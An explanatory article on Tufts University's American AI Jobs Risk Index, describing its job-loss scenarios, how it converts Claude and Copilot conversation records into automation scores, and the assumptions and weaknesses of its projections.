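# The American AI Jobs Risk Index from Tufts University

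## What the index measures and what it found

The American AI Jobs Risk Index estimates how many jobs in the United States artificial intelligence could eliminate within two to five years, by occupation, industry and place. Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University's Fletcher School, released it on 24 March 2026. The full results are in Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* The title compares the Rust Belt, the declining manufacturing region of the Midwest and Northeast, with "wired belts", the technology hubs and university towns where Digital Planet expects AI to remove the largest share of jobs.

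Bhaskar Chakravorti, chair of Digital Planet and dean of global business at the Fletcher School, carried out the study with Christina Filipovic and Abidemi Adisa. Seven graduate student analysts worked with them. Two American philanthropic organisations, the Heising-Simons Foundation and Omidyar Network, funded the study.

The index appeared during a public argument about AI's effect on jobs. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20% within five years. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, dismissed such worries as a hoax. Economists had meanwhile produced several rankings of the occupations AI could affect. These agreed fairly well on the kinds of job (well-paid, technical, administrative) but much less on the size of the effect. Digital Planet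 set out to estimate how many jobs were at risk.

### The headline figures

The American AI Jobs Risk Index presents three scenarios, which differ in how fast employers and workers adopt AI. The most commonly quoted figure comes from the median scenario.

| | Slower adoption | Median scenario | Faster adoption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jobs at risk | 2.7 million | 9.3 million | 19.5 million |
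| Share of the 151 million jobs analysed | about 2% | about 6% | about 13% |
| Yearly pay attached to those jobs | $200 billion | $757 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Share of all wages and salaries | about 2% | about 7.5% | about 15% |

The term "median" may mislead, because The American AI Jobs Risk Index uses it for a chosen intermediate adoption path rather than the midpoint of a set of results. The index assigns no probability to any of the three columns and describes its findings as "scenario-based rather than deterministic". The high figure is seven times the low one, and that spread covers only uncertainty about adoption. The true number could fall outside the range if there is an error elsewhere, such as in the step from automated tasks to lost jobs.

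The share of pay at risk is larger than the share of jobs at risk because those jobs pay more than average. Dividing the total income at risk by the number of jobs at risk gives about $81,000 a year per job, compared with roughly $66,000 for the average job in the analysis. Programmers, writers and analysts account for much of the total, while cooks and roofers add very little. The income figure counts the full yearly pay of every lost job. It doesn't subtract what the people who held those jobs would earn in their next ones, so it is an upper limit on what households would lose from these job losses.

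### Exposure and vulnerability

Much of the earlier research studied exposure, which is the extent to which AI can be used for a job's tasks, regardless of what then happens to the job. For example, if a tax adviser starts drafting client letters with a chatbot, the job's exposure is the same whether the adviser takes on more clients or the firm decides it needs fewer advisers.

Digital Planet uses "vulnerability" to mean the projected percentage of an occupation's jobs lost to AI. It sometimes defines the term more loosely, as the likelihood that exposure will lead to job loss or "significant restructuring", but the published figures count only lost jobs, not jobs that AI changes without removing. Computer programmers have a vulnerability of 55%, which means the occupation would employ 55% fewer people than it does now, not that each programmer has a 55% chance of dismissal.

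According to The American AI Jobs Risk Index, earlier studies stopped at exposure because they defined their subject as closeness to the technology, not as an outcome in the labour market. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could at least halve the time a piece of work takes. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues had earlier scored how well machine learning suits each kind of work, and Edward Felten and colleagues had linked progress in AI to 52 human abilities that jobs call for. None of these measures requires knowing whether any firm has bought the technology or what it then did with its staff.

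Goldman Sachs had already estimated that AI would displace 6 to 7% of jobs, with a wider range of 3 to 14%, when The Fletcher School's launch statement, *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, called the index "first-of-its-kind". Digital Planet cites the bank's estimate as broadly consistent with its own result. The index is more distinctive for its detail, ranking 784 occupations, 530 metropolitan and non-metropolitan areas, 50 states and 20 industry sectors on one scale of projected loss.

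Digital Planet also publishes an exposure score, a weighted average of the three sets of exposure ratings just described. The weights are about 46% for Eloundou's, 36% for Brynjolfsson's and 18% for Felten's. This score is not the first stage of the job-loss estimate. The authors derived the weights by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the mix of several measures that captures the most variation among them. They call this approach objective, but a measure can get a high weight because it correlates with the others, which doesn't prove it is accurate. When an occupation lacks one of the three ratings, they scale up the weights of the others. The published scores run from 0 for roof bolters in mines to 100 for web and digital interface designers.

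The job-loss calculation starts from records of what people do with chatbots and uses none of these scores. Exposure and vulnerability are calculated separately from different data, so an occupation can rank high on one and lower on the other. The American AI Jobs Risk Index describes exposure as "translating" into job loss, but it does not calculate vulnerability by multiplying exposure by the probability that a job disappears.

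*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, a January 2026 study by Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, also separates exposure from job loss. It treats exposure as possible changes to tasks, only some of which will end in job loss, and then assesses how well workers could cope if they lost their jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with an above-median capacity to adapt. Another 6.1 million have high exposure and low capacity to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative work. Digital Planet's vulnerability measure doesn't include capacity to adapt, so it counts each lost job equally, whoever held it and however quickly that person finds another.

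### Tasks, work activities and job counts

The American AI Jobs Risk Index breaks down occupations by task using O*NET, the US government's database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of each occupation. O*NET describes each task in about a sentence. Survey respondents rate how often they perform each task on a seven-step scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". The index uses these ratings to estimate how many times a year an average worker in the occupation does each task.

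O*NET also sorts tasks into work activities, categories that group similar tasks across occupations. Each task belongs to one or more of about 2,000 "detailed" activities, and each detailed activity belongs to exactly one broader "intermediate" activity. The index measures AI use at the intermediate level. This lets it combine data from different chatbots and apply findings from one occupation to another, but the categories are broad. The methodology for Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* gives the example of "Provide information or assistance to the public." This intermediate activity covers writing headlines and captions, which O*NET lists as a task for proofreaders, as well as a bailiff's task of announcing that the judge is entering the courtroom. Both tasks receive the same automation score, the share of the task that the index takes to be done by AI, even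 though chatbots are used to write headlines and not to announce judges. To compensate, the index later reduces the projected losses in physical jobs.

O*NET doesn't count workers, so the index takes its employment and wage figures from the May 2024 Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), the official US counts of jobs and pay by occupation, industry and area. The index covers 151 million jobs rather than the whole workforce, partly because it drops entries missing either an employment figure or a median wage, and partly because OEWS excludes the self-employed. Freelance writers are therefore not included in the 9.3 million, even though writers and authors top the ranking of occupations.

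### The calculation in eight steps

1. The authors take data on conversations with two chatbots, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. For each intermediate work activity they estimate how much of the use hands the work over to AI, as opposed to augmentation, in which a person stays involved in the task.
2. They divide this by the activity's share of all work done in the economy. Heavy chatbot use counts for more if the activity is rare.
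3. The result has no natural unit, so they have to fix a starting level. They assume that the most automated tasks are already 25% automated, which they call the automation factor, and scale all other tasks to match.
4. They assume that every task follows the same S-shaped curve of adoption and move each one along it by the same distance, the time progression. In the median scenario a task that is 1% automated today ends at 60%, and one that is 25% automated ends at 98%.
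5. They subtract the automated work from each occupation. This leaves fewer tasks, and often a different average level of expertise, meaning how much training the tasks demand.
6. They convert these two changes into a percentage of jobs lost, with an equation that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson fitted to employment changes over recent decades.
7. They reduce the loss in occupations with physical work. Depending on a score called the physicality coefficient, an occupation keeps all of its projected loss, two thirds, one third or none. They also set the loss for legislators to zero, since market forces don't determine how many legislators there are.
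8. They multiply each occupation's percentage by its OEWS job count, and the lost jobs by the occupation's median wage. Sums over occupations then give the totals for industries, areas and the country.

The chatbot records and job counts are observed data, but Digital Planet chose the 25% starting level and the distance along the curve, and these two numbers largely determine how much of each job ends up automated. Digital Planet states that a unit of time progression has no set conversion into calendar years, so the horizon of two to five years attached to the 9.3 million is a judgement added to the model's output.

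### What the total leaves out

The American AI Jobs Risk Index deliberately excludes any new jobs that AI may create. Its figure of 9.3 million is therefore a gross loss, not a prediction that American employment will fall by that amount. The report justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the evidence on job creation is too thin. The World Economic Forum, for example, projects substantial new employment, but relies largely on employer surveys and forward-looking estimates rather than observed outcomes. This criticism is fair, but the index is also a forward-looking estimate, and it holds only job creation to the stricter standard.

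The total is a projection, not a count of observed layoffs, and an occupation can shrink without dismissals if employers stop replacing people who leave. The American AI Jobs Risk Index predicts something like this, with the effects often reaching lower-level and entry-level hiring first. It also lists factors that could delay or prevent losses, including licensing rules (which protect radiologists whatever the technology can do), union bargaining, regulation, and the time firms need to replace old systems and retrain staff. According to the report, disruption may be slow at first and then sharper. Apart from the reduction for physical work and the exception for legislators, the calculation has no separate term for any of this, so a licensed occupation and an unlicensed one with the same tasks would have the same projected loss.

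Digital Planet promised to update the index regularly but had not issued a second edition by early December 2026, so the March figures remain the latest. The research spotlight in Digital Planet's June bulletin (2026) covered a different product, the Digital Evolution Index, which compares 125 economies. Its August bulletin (Digital Planet, 2026) summarised a *Foreign Policy* article by Chakravorti that still used the March totals for jobs and income. The index's chatbot records come from studies published in July and September 2025, so its projections start from data on AI use that were already at least six months old when the index came out.

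## How chatbot conversations become a measure of automation

Digital Planet turns Anthropic's and Microsoft's chatbot records into separate scores for the 332 intermediate work activities in O*NET, then combines the two sets of scores. Neither company collected its records to forecast job losses.

### Conversations with Claude

Anthropic publishes data on what people use Claude for in a series called the Anthropic Economic Index. Digital Planet used the September 2025 release, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* by Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025). It covers 1 million conversations from August 2025, all from free and individual paid accounts on the chat service Claude.ai. People in the United States held 21.6% of them, or about 216,000.

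Claude sorts the conversations using a method that Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) described in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* for the first release. It matches each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 task descriptions in O*NET. Because that list is too long to search at once, Handa and colleagues arranged the tasks in a tree, and Claude works down from broad groups to a single task. Claude also assigns each conversation to one of five types of interaction, two of which count as automation and three as augmentation.

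| Type | Class | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Directive | Automation | The user hands over a whole task with little further exchange | Formatting a technical document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | The AI does the task while the user reports the results back | Repairing a script as the user passes on each new error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | User and AI refine a piece of work together | Drafting a marketing strategy, then adding targets |
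| Learning | Augmentation | The user asks for information or an explanation | Explaining how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | The user asks for a check on finished work | Looking for faults in a database query |

In August 2025, directive conversations made up 39% of the total, up from 27% eight months earlier. The two automation types together came to about 49%.

For each O*NET task, Digital Planet multiplies the number of American conversations by the share classed as automation. A task with 400 American conversations, 45% of them classed as automation, scores 180. Digital Planet then adds up the task scores under each work activity, splitting a task's score equally if the task belongs to several detailed activities. The total is an estimate of how many American conversations in the sample handed that activity to Claude.

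The conversation counts cover the United States, but the automation shares are based on worldwide use. Appel and colleagues found that people delegate whole tasks less often in countries with heavy use per person, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. The United States is one of these countries, so the worldwide shares probably overstate American automation. This would not affect the results if the overstatement were the same for every task, because the later steps keep only the proportions between activities.

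Tasks missing from Anthropic's data get a score of zero. That will often be right, but Anthropic withholds rare tasks to protect users' privacy. In the first release, Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five different accounts. If the September release had a similar minimum, some of the zeros are false, most likely for tasks in small, specialised occupations. Pooling tasks into work activities reduces this error, since a missing task takes on the score of better-documented tasks in the same activity.

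### Conversations with Copilot

The Copilot data come from *Working with AI*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). It uses a random sample of about 100,000 conversations that people in the United States had with Bing Copilot, a free public chatbot, between January and September 2024. A second sample of the same size contains conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down, but Digital Planet doesn't use the ratings.

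OpenAI's GPT-4o classified each conversation by which work activities matched the user's goal and, separately, which matched what Copilot did. If someone asks how to fix a printer, the user's goal is repairing equipment, while Copilot's action is giving technical advice. An average conversation matched about three activities on the user's side and six on Copilot's, and each activity received an equal share of the conversation. GPT-4o also assessed whether Copilot had completed the user's task (success) and how much of the activity Copilot had shown it could handle, on a six-step scale from "none" to "complete" (scope).

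These labels are only moderately reliable. Tomlinson and colleagues had people label 195 conversations and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between GPT-4o and people. The researchers attribute the disagreement to blurred boundaries between activities, which often leave no clear right answer.

The Copilot study doesn't sort conversations into automation and augmentation, so Digital Planet had to construct a substitute. For each activity it calculates two products:

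- user's side = share of conversations × success rate × scope
- AI's side = share of conversations × success rate × scope

It keeps the lower of the two. The reasoning is that when AI automates a task, the user's goal and the AI's action are the same. For example, the user wants an advertisement and Copilot writes one.

However, Digital Planet compares totals across conversations, not the goal and action within each one. Some people may want help answering customers, while Copilot explains a product to them. In other conversations, Copilot may answer questions from shoppers who only want to buy something. Answering customers would then score well as both a goal and an action, even if the two never matched in the same conversation. In 40% of conversations, Tomlinson and colleagues found no overlap between the activities people wanted help with and those Copilot performed. The lower product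 is therefore closer to an upper limit on automation than to a measurement of it.

### Combining the scores and dividing by frequency

Digital Planet divides the Claude scores and the Copilot scores by their respective totals, so that each set adds up to 1. It then adds the two scores for each activity. The two sources get equal weight, although the Claude sample has about twice as many American conversations and is roughly a year newer.

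This step removes any information about the overall level of automation. The Claude scores would add up to 1 whether users delegated 10% of their conversations or 90%. The chatbot data show which activities people delegate more than others, while the overall level comes from the assumed 25% starting point.

Next, Digital Planet estimates how often each activity is performed across the economy. It converts O*NET's seven frequency ratings into yearly counts of 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080, and averages them across the survey respondents in an occupation. It multiplies the average by the task's relevance, to account for workers whose jobs don't include the task, and by the number of people in the occupation. Suppose half the respondents do a task daily (260 times a year) and half do it more than weekly (104 times). The average is 182. If the task is relevant to 80% of workers, the average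 falls to about 146, and an occupation of 10,000 people performs the task about 1.46 million times a year. Digital Planet then adds up these yearly totals for all tasks under an activity and divides by the total for all activities to get the activity's share of American work.

This share measures how often people do an activity, not how long they spend on it. An hourly phone call counts 2,080 times a year, while a report that takes three months to write counts once. Activities with long, infrequent tasks therefore seem to make up less of people's work than they do, and dividing by that smaller share raises their automation scores. Digital Planet took the method from Tomlinson and colleagues, who call the result a rough estimate. They use it to compare Copilot use with the work Americans do, but not in their own occupation scores.

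### An invented example

A hypothetical economy has only three activities: writing marketing text, answering customers' questions and keeping stock records. For simplicity, Copilot's success rate is 80% and its scope is 0.5 throughout. If writing marketing text is the user's goal in 50% of conversations and Copilot's action in 20%, multiplying each share by the success rate and scope gives 0.20 for the goal and 0.08 for the action.

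| | Marketing text | Customer questions | Stock records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Claude conversations | 600 | 200 | 300 |
| Share classed as automation | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Automated conversations | 300 | 50 | 150 |
| **Claude score** (divided by 500) | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Copilot, user's side | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Copilot, AI's side | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Lower of the two | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
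| **Copilot score** (divided by 0.20) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| **Combined score** | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Share of all work | 5% | 75% | 20% |
| **Combined score ÷ share of work** | 20 | 0.8 | 2 |

Customer questions have a higher combined score than stock records but end up lower because people answer so many of them without AI. Scaling the top activity, marketing text, to 25% then puts stock records at 2.5% and customer questions at 1%.

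The estimate of how common the top activity is affects the figures for all the other activities. If marketing text made up 10% of work instead of 5%, its result would halve to 10. The scaling would lift it back to 25%, and the figures for the other two activities would roughly double, even though people's use of AI for them had not changed.

### Whose conversations these are

Claude's users are a poor match for the American workforce. Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 regular users for the June 2026 release of its Economic Index. Around 30% worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which account for 4% of US employment, and only 12% were women. The survey covers users worldwide and leaves out infrequent ones, so it may exaggerate the imbalance, but a fuller sample would probably still show one.

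In the same release, about 35% of weekday conversations and just under half of weekend ones were for personal use. Handa and colleagues tried to remove conversations unrelated to any occupational task, but a personal request for diet advice still counts toward dietitians' work. They also found many schoolwork requests, such as geometry problems, among the directive conversations. These requests raise the automation scores of activities that some adults do for pay.

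Copilot's sample is skewed in a different way. Bing Copilot was a free consumer product, and gathering information alone made up 23% of what its users wanted. Tomlinson and colleagues guard against such distortions in their own scores by treating every activity with at least 0.05% of use alike, then adjusting for success and scope. Digital Planet multiplies by the raw share instead, because it needed to measure how heavily people use AI for each activity and a simple threshold can't do that. As a result, its scores depend much more on who happened to be using Bing in 2024.

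Digital Planet's American counts miss much of the use by companies. Businesses often connect their own software to Claude through an API, which lets programs send requests without a person typing in a chat window. The counts leave out this traffic because Appel and colleagues published geographic breakdowns only for Claude.ai. They found automation in 77% of API traffic, against about 50% on Claude.ai, but the overall level of automation drops out of the index's calculation, so the difference in the kinds of work matters more. API traffic contains more coding and office administration than Claude.ai, and less education and writing, so the index probably scores office administration too low relative to writing.

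It also omits ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the version of Copilot built into Microsoft's office software. Gemini may matter most for manual trades. According to TechInformed, a Google study found that car mechanics' conversations included images or other non-text material more than twice as often as workplace conversations in general. If a mechanic sends Gemini a photo of a worn part and asks what is wrong, neither of Digital Planet's sources includes that conversation.

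### Whether an automated conversation removes a task

A conversation is classed as automation when Claude produces something with little back-and-forth, whatever the user does with it afterwards. Handa and colleagues point out that people may edit the answer outside the chat window, check it against other sources or use it only as inspiration, so they think the true share of augmentation may be higher than their figures.

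Feedback loop conversations are an especially poor fit for the index. The vast majority involved coding and debugging, with the user repeatedly passing error messages back to Claude. The programmer still runs the code, reports failures and decides when the result is good enough. Calling this automation makes sense in a study of how people talk to a chatbot, but it overstates how much work no longer needs a programmer.

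A delegated task does not always replace work that somebody was doing before. A shop owner who has Claude write a newsletter may never have paid anyone to write one. The calculation cannot distinguish this extra output from work that a copywriter has lost, and it subtracts both from existing jobs.

Tomlinson and colleagues warn against the inference that Digital Planet draws. They write that it "would be a mistake" to conclude that occupations where AI performs many of the activities will lose jobs or pay, and that those where AI assists will see higher wages, because the later effects of a technology are hard to predict. Their example is the cash machine, which took over one of a bank teller's core tasks. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. The researchers worked for Microsoft, which has an interest in playing down job losses, but the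 point doesn't depend on their impartiality, because their data record activities in conversations and contain no employment outcomes.

Digital Planet can reply that its job-loss equation, fitted to past employment changes, reflects what employers did when tasks disappeared. That is a reasonable answer to the cash machine example if the tasks entered into the equation have disappeared, but the chatbot data can't show that they have.

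Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which shares its title with the Copilot study, draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. The reduced hiring supports the index's idea that jobs can disappear without dismissals. The reorganised roles fit less well with its method, which deletes tasks from a fixed list and leaves the rest of the job unchanged. Because all 58 companies are Anthropic's customers, the interviews provide little evidence about employers who tried AI and gave up.

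### What a survey of workers shows

Another way to find out which tasks involve AI is to ask the people who do them. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ran four rounds of an online survey between August 2025 and May 2026, with about 5,000 respondents in each. They designed the sample to represent American adults aged 18 to 64. Each worker named their occupation, saw its ten most important detailed work activities from O*NET, and marked which ones they performed and which ones generative AI regularly helped with.

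Bick and colleagues also provide a formula that clarifies what Digital Planet's division by frequency does. The number of chats about a task is

chats = frequency of the task × adoption rate × chats needed per task

where the adoption rate is the share of workers doing the task who use AI for it. Dividing by frequency, as the index does, removes the first term. This is a real improvement on using raw chat counts, which would mostly reward common tasks. But it leaves adoption multiplied by the number of chats each task takes. If building a web page takes twenty conversations and writing a reference letter takes one, the web page scores twenty times higher at the same rate of adoption.

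The distribution of AI use across work activities differs sharply between the survey and the chat records. Across the 332 activities, the survey's shares have a correlation of 0.34 with Claude's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The correlation between the two chatbots' shares is only 0.08, although the activities rank in a fairly similar order for both (a rank correlation of 0.62). The difference is in the size of the largest shares. The ten largest activities make up 46% of Claude use and 61% of Copilot use, but only 22% of AI use in the survey. Bick and colleagues made these comparisons with an earlier Claude release, from March 2025, and included augmentation. The scores in the index would therefore not match exactly, but the concentration probably remains.

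Bick and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing information about the user. A conversation can show that someone is polishing a paragraph but not whether that person is an editor, a lawyer or a nurse, so the classifier tends to assign a generic label. Editing written material accounts for 3.7% of Claude conversations and 1.6% of Copilot's, but 0.1% of AI use in the survey. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing. Most people edit as part of another task, such as preparing a report.

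This distorts the index more than it would a simple ranking of chatbot uses, because Digital Planet assigns the scores back to occupations. When an accountant asks Claude to tidy up a report, the conversation may count as editing, and the resulting automation is then attributed to editors and proofreaders. Dividing by frequency increases the distortion, because the conversations come from the whole workforce, while the count of how often people edit covers only the few occupations that have editing on their O*NET task lists.

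In the survey, 52% of workers who design computer systems use AI for that activity, compared with 34% of those who direct an organisation's operations, so the first rate is about one and a half times the second. In the Claude data, designing systems accounts for 16.7% of conversations and directing operations for 0.2%, although nearly four times as many workers are in occupations that include directing operations. Dividing each share by the proportion of workers in occupations that include the activity (a cruder correction than Digital Planet's) makes designing systems about 300 times as AI-intensive as directing operations.

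The true ratio is probably between these two. The survey counts a worker who uses AI once a week the same as one who uses it all day, and programmers may well be heavy users. It also relies on people noticing and remembering their AI use, and it measures whether AI helps with work, not how much of it AI automates. Still, a factor of 300 seems much more likely to come from how chats are classified and counted than from a real difference between the two kinds of work. A survey that starts with the worker's occupation is a better basis for assigning automation to occupations, though it would need an extra question about how much of the task AI does.

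The survey also found uneven adoption among people doing the same work. Only 2.8% of detailed activities had an adoption rate above 50%, and none exceeded 70%. The task explained about 11% of the variation in use, and the task and the person together explained 44%. Chat records contain no information about people who don't use AI, so the index gives every worker in an occupation the same starting level of automation.

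### How use has changed since the data were taken

The share of automation on Claude.ai rose from 43% in the first release, which covered December 2024 and January 2025, to 49% in August 2025. By November 2025 it had fallen to 45%, with augmentation at 52%, according to Anthropic's January 2026 release as quoted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals. A four-point change is hard to interpret because the choice of classifier can produce one. When Appel and colleagues reclassified the August 2025 conversations with an older Claude model, the automation share dropped from 49% to 45%. A uniform rise or fall would not change the index, since only the proportions between activities count.

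A change in how use is spread across tasks would matter more. Anthropic published its next release, with data from 5 to 12 February, on 24 March 2026, the same day that Digital Planet launched the index, as PPC Land reported. The ten most common tasks had fallen from 24% of Claude.ai traffic in November to 19% in February, according to The Decoder. Less concentrated use would tend to lower the index's highest scores and raise the scores of activities further down the list.

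The larger shift is away from chat. In its June 2026 release, Anthropic reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that the model carries out by itself in two other products, Claude Code and Cowork, and that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. For blog posts, the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took a single instruction. Anthropic rated the model's autonomy higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and attributed about two thirds of the overall gap to people delegating more of the same work. The Copilot conversations date from 2024, well before this change, and Tomlinson and colleagues name the age of their data as its main limitation.

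However, the ranking of tasks by AI use has been fairly stable. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, adoption rates by work activity in November 2025 correlated at 0.73 to 0.76 with those in the rounds before and after, up to May 2026. So people seem to be using AI for much the same tasks as when Digital Planet's Claude data were collected, but handing over more of each task when they use the newer products. An updated index would probably rank activities in broadly the same order. There would be firmer grounds for calling the top ones automated, but measuring how much work is delegated would require data from Claude Code, Cowork and company systems.

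## How the index projects automation forward

The chatbot scores show how work activities compare with one another, but not the overall level of automation or its rate of change. Digital Planet chose its own numbers for both, using an automation factor of 25% and a time progression of 5 units.

### The 25% starting level

The activity with the highest score starts at 25% automated, and the others scale in proportion, so an activity with a tenth of the top score starts at 2.5%.

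The methodology presents the 25% as an assumption and includes no evidence for it. The Fletcher School says the index draws on current research into AI adoption, but the methodology does not derive the 25% or the 5 units from such research.

The 25% figure is conceivable for a heavily used activity. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 52% of workers who design computer systems used AI for that activity. If AI did half of the task for each of them, the activity would be about 26% automated. But half is a guess, and other evidence suggests a lower share. ThePrint reports that in Google's ATLAS study of AI use, fewer than one interaction in ten completed a task from start to finish. That is an average over all kinds of use, so a few activities could still be at 25%.

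### One curve for every task

A logistic curve is S-shaped. It rises slowly from near zero, climbs fastest at 50% and levels off towards 100%. Digital Planet assumes that all tasks lie on the same logistic curve, at points that match their starting levels, and moves each of them 5 units along it. For a task with starting level p, the projected level is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(x + 5)), where x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

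Here x is the task's starting position on the curve, ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718.

The calculation is easier to follow with odds, meaning the automated share of a task divided by the share people still do. Moving 5 units multiplies the odds by e^5, or about 148. A task that is 2.5% automated has odds of 0.025 ÷ 0.975, or 0.0256. Multiplying by 148 gives 3.8, and converting back to a share (3.8 ÷ 4.8) gives 79%. A task that starts at 25% ends at 98%, and one that starts at 0.25% ends at 27%.

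The top task's level roughly quadruples, while the 0.25% task's level rises more than a hundredfold. In the invented economy used earlier, marketing text would go from 25% to 98%, stock records from 2.5% to 79%, and customer questions from 1% to 60%. Automation would rise from 2.5% to 66% of all work. Customer questions, the activity where people used AI least, would account for 45 of those 66 points.

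An activity with no recorded automation in either chatbot's data stays at zero, because zero odds multiplied by 148 are still zero, while an activity with very little recorded use can end at 27%. For rare kinds of work, a few more or fewer conversations in the sample could therefore change the projection substantially.

The single curve also treats low use as an early stage of adoption. That may be right when AI does a task well but cautious employers have not let it do the task. But use may also be low because AI does the task badly, or because customers want to deal with a person. The formula moves both kinds of task towards 100% at the same pace. If a task could never be more than half automated, the same 5 units would take it from 2.5% to 44% instead of 79%.

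### Sensitivity to the two assumptions

The table shows how much the distance matters. The columns for 3 and 7 units are illustrations, not settings that Digital Planet has published.

| Starting level | After 3 units (illustration) | After 5 units (median scenario) | After 7 units (illustration) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 87% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 2.5% | 34% | 79% | 97% |
| 1% | 17% | 60% | 92% |
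| 0.25% | 5% | 27% | 73% |

Tasks that start with the highest levels of automation become mostly automated whatever distance the projection uses. The choice of distance matters much more for tasks that start at around 1%, where the result can be a minor change to a job or the loss of nearly all the work in that task.

The 25% starting level has a similar effect. Halving it to 12.5% halves every other starting level too. The top task still reaches 95%, but the task that would have started at 2.5% now starts at 1.25% and ends at 65% instead of 79%. The task that would have started at 0.25% ends at 16% instead of 27%.

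The two assumptions can also offset each other. A starting level of 12.5% with a distance of 5.7 units gives almost the same projections as 25% with 5 units. A plausible total therefore doesn't show that either number is right, because a starting level that is too high can be offset by a distance that is too short.

Errors in the chatbot scores have uneven effects on the curve's results. For example, the ratio between designing computer systems and directing an organisation's operations was about 300 to 1 in the chat records but 1.5 to 1 in the survey by Bick and colleagues. If designing systems starts at 25%, directing operations would start at 0.08% and end at 11% with the chat ratio, or start at 17% and end at 97% with the survey ratio. The survey doesn't measure how much of the work AI does, so 97% is no better an estimate than 11%. But the 25% assumption gives moderate results only because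 chatbot use is so concentrated in a few activities. Applying the same two numbers to the survey's flatter pattern would give almost complete automation.

### Where the range of 2.7 to 19.5 million comes from

Presumably, tasks move a shorter distance along the curve in the slower scenario than in the median one, and a longer distance in the faster scenario. The methodology gives only the baseline of 5 units, and neither the main report nor Digital Planet's appendix gives the slower and faster settings. Anyone who wants to reproduce the range has to look for them in the separate data download or infer them from the results.

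The job-loss totals put rough limits on how far the slower and faster scenarios move along the logistic curve. Moving one unit multiplies a task's automated share by at most 2.7. The median job-loss total is 3.4 times the slower one, so if job losses grow no faster than automation, the slower scenario must move about 3.8 units or fewer. By the same reasoning, the faster scenario must move about 5.7 units or more. The illustrative values of 3 and 7 fit these limits, but so do many other pairs.

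The ends of the range come from running the same calculation with different chosen distances, so the range is not a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, and its width reflects random variation in the data. A larger sample of chatbot conversations would not narrow the index's range. Digital Planet calls the range "plausible", which is a judgement about adoption.

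Press reports have sometimes mixed up the scenarios. Fortune's *The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) paired the 9.3 million jobs with $200 billion in lost income, a figure from the slower scenario. That pairing would mean the threatened jobs pay about $21,500 a year instead of about $81,000. The mistake is easy to make because Digital Planet's summary gives the median number of jobs and, in the next sentence, only the range for income. Search Engine Journal's *New AI Jobs Index Ranks 784 Occupations By Loss Risk* kept the two scenarios' figures separate.

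### Tipping point occupations

Digital Planet identifies 33 "tipping point" occupations, employing 4.9 million people, whose projected job loss swings from under 10% to over 40%. A 10% loss would be 490,000 jobs, and a 40% loss would be almost 2 million.

The report says the swing happens over the next two to five years, but the swing could equally describe the difference between slower and faster adoption, because the formula has only one variable for both time and adoption speed. A task that has moved 5 units may have moved quickly for two years or slowly for five.

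The steep middle of the curve produces these swings. Take an occupation whose tasks all start at 0.7%. After 3 units they are 12% automated, after 5 units 51%, and after 7 units 89%. By Digital Planet's rule of thumb, each percentage point of automation reduces employment by about 0.75 percentage points, so the job loss is about 9% after 3 units and passes 40% shortly after 5. An occupation whose tasks start at 25%, the top level, has no such swing because its projected loss is already high after 3 units.

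Tipping point occupations are therefore likely to be ones with little recorded AI use so far, and small errors in the chatbot data matter most for them. If the true starting level in the example were half as high, at 0.35%, the tasks would be 34% automated after 5 units instead of 51%. Halving the starting level at the top of the ranking would change the result by only about 3 percentage points.

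Digital Planet suggests that the tipping points can help governments direct retraining to the workers most likely to benefit, but they seem more useful as a list of occupations to monitor. In the index, the outcome for these workers depends heavily on how quickly AI is adopted, but the index can't predict which outcome will occur. Retraining people out of an occupation that then loses under 10% of its jobs would be a costly mistake.

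### From units to years

Units of time progression have no fixed length in years, so the horizon of two to five years allows for very different speeds of automation. Covering 5 units in two years would multiply each task's odds of automation by about 12 every year, while covering them in five years would multiply the odds by 2.7 every year. The documents don't explain why the horizon isn't one year or ten.

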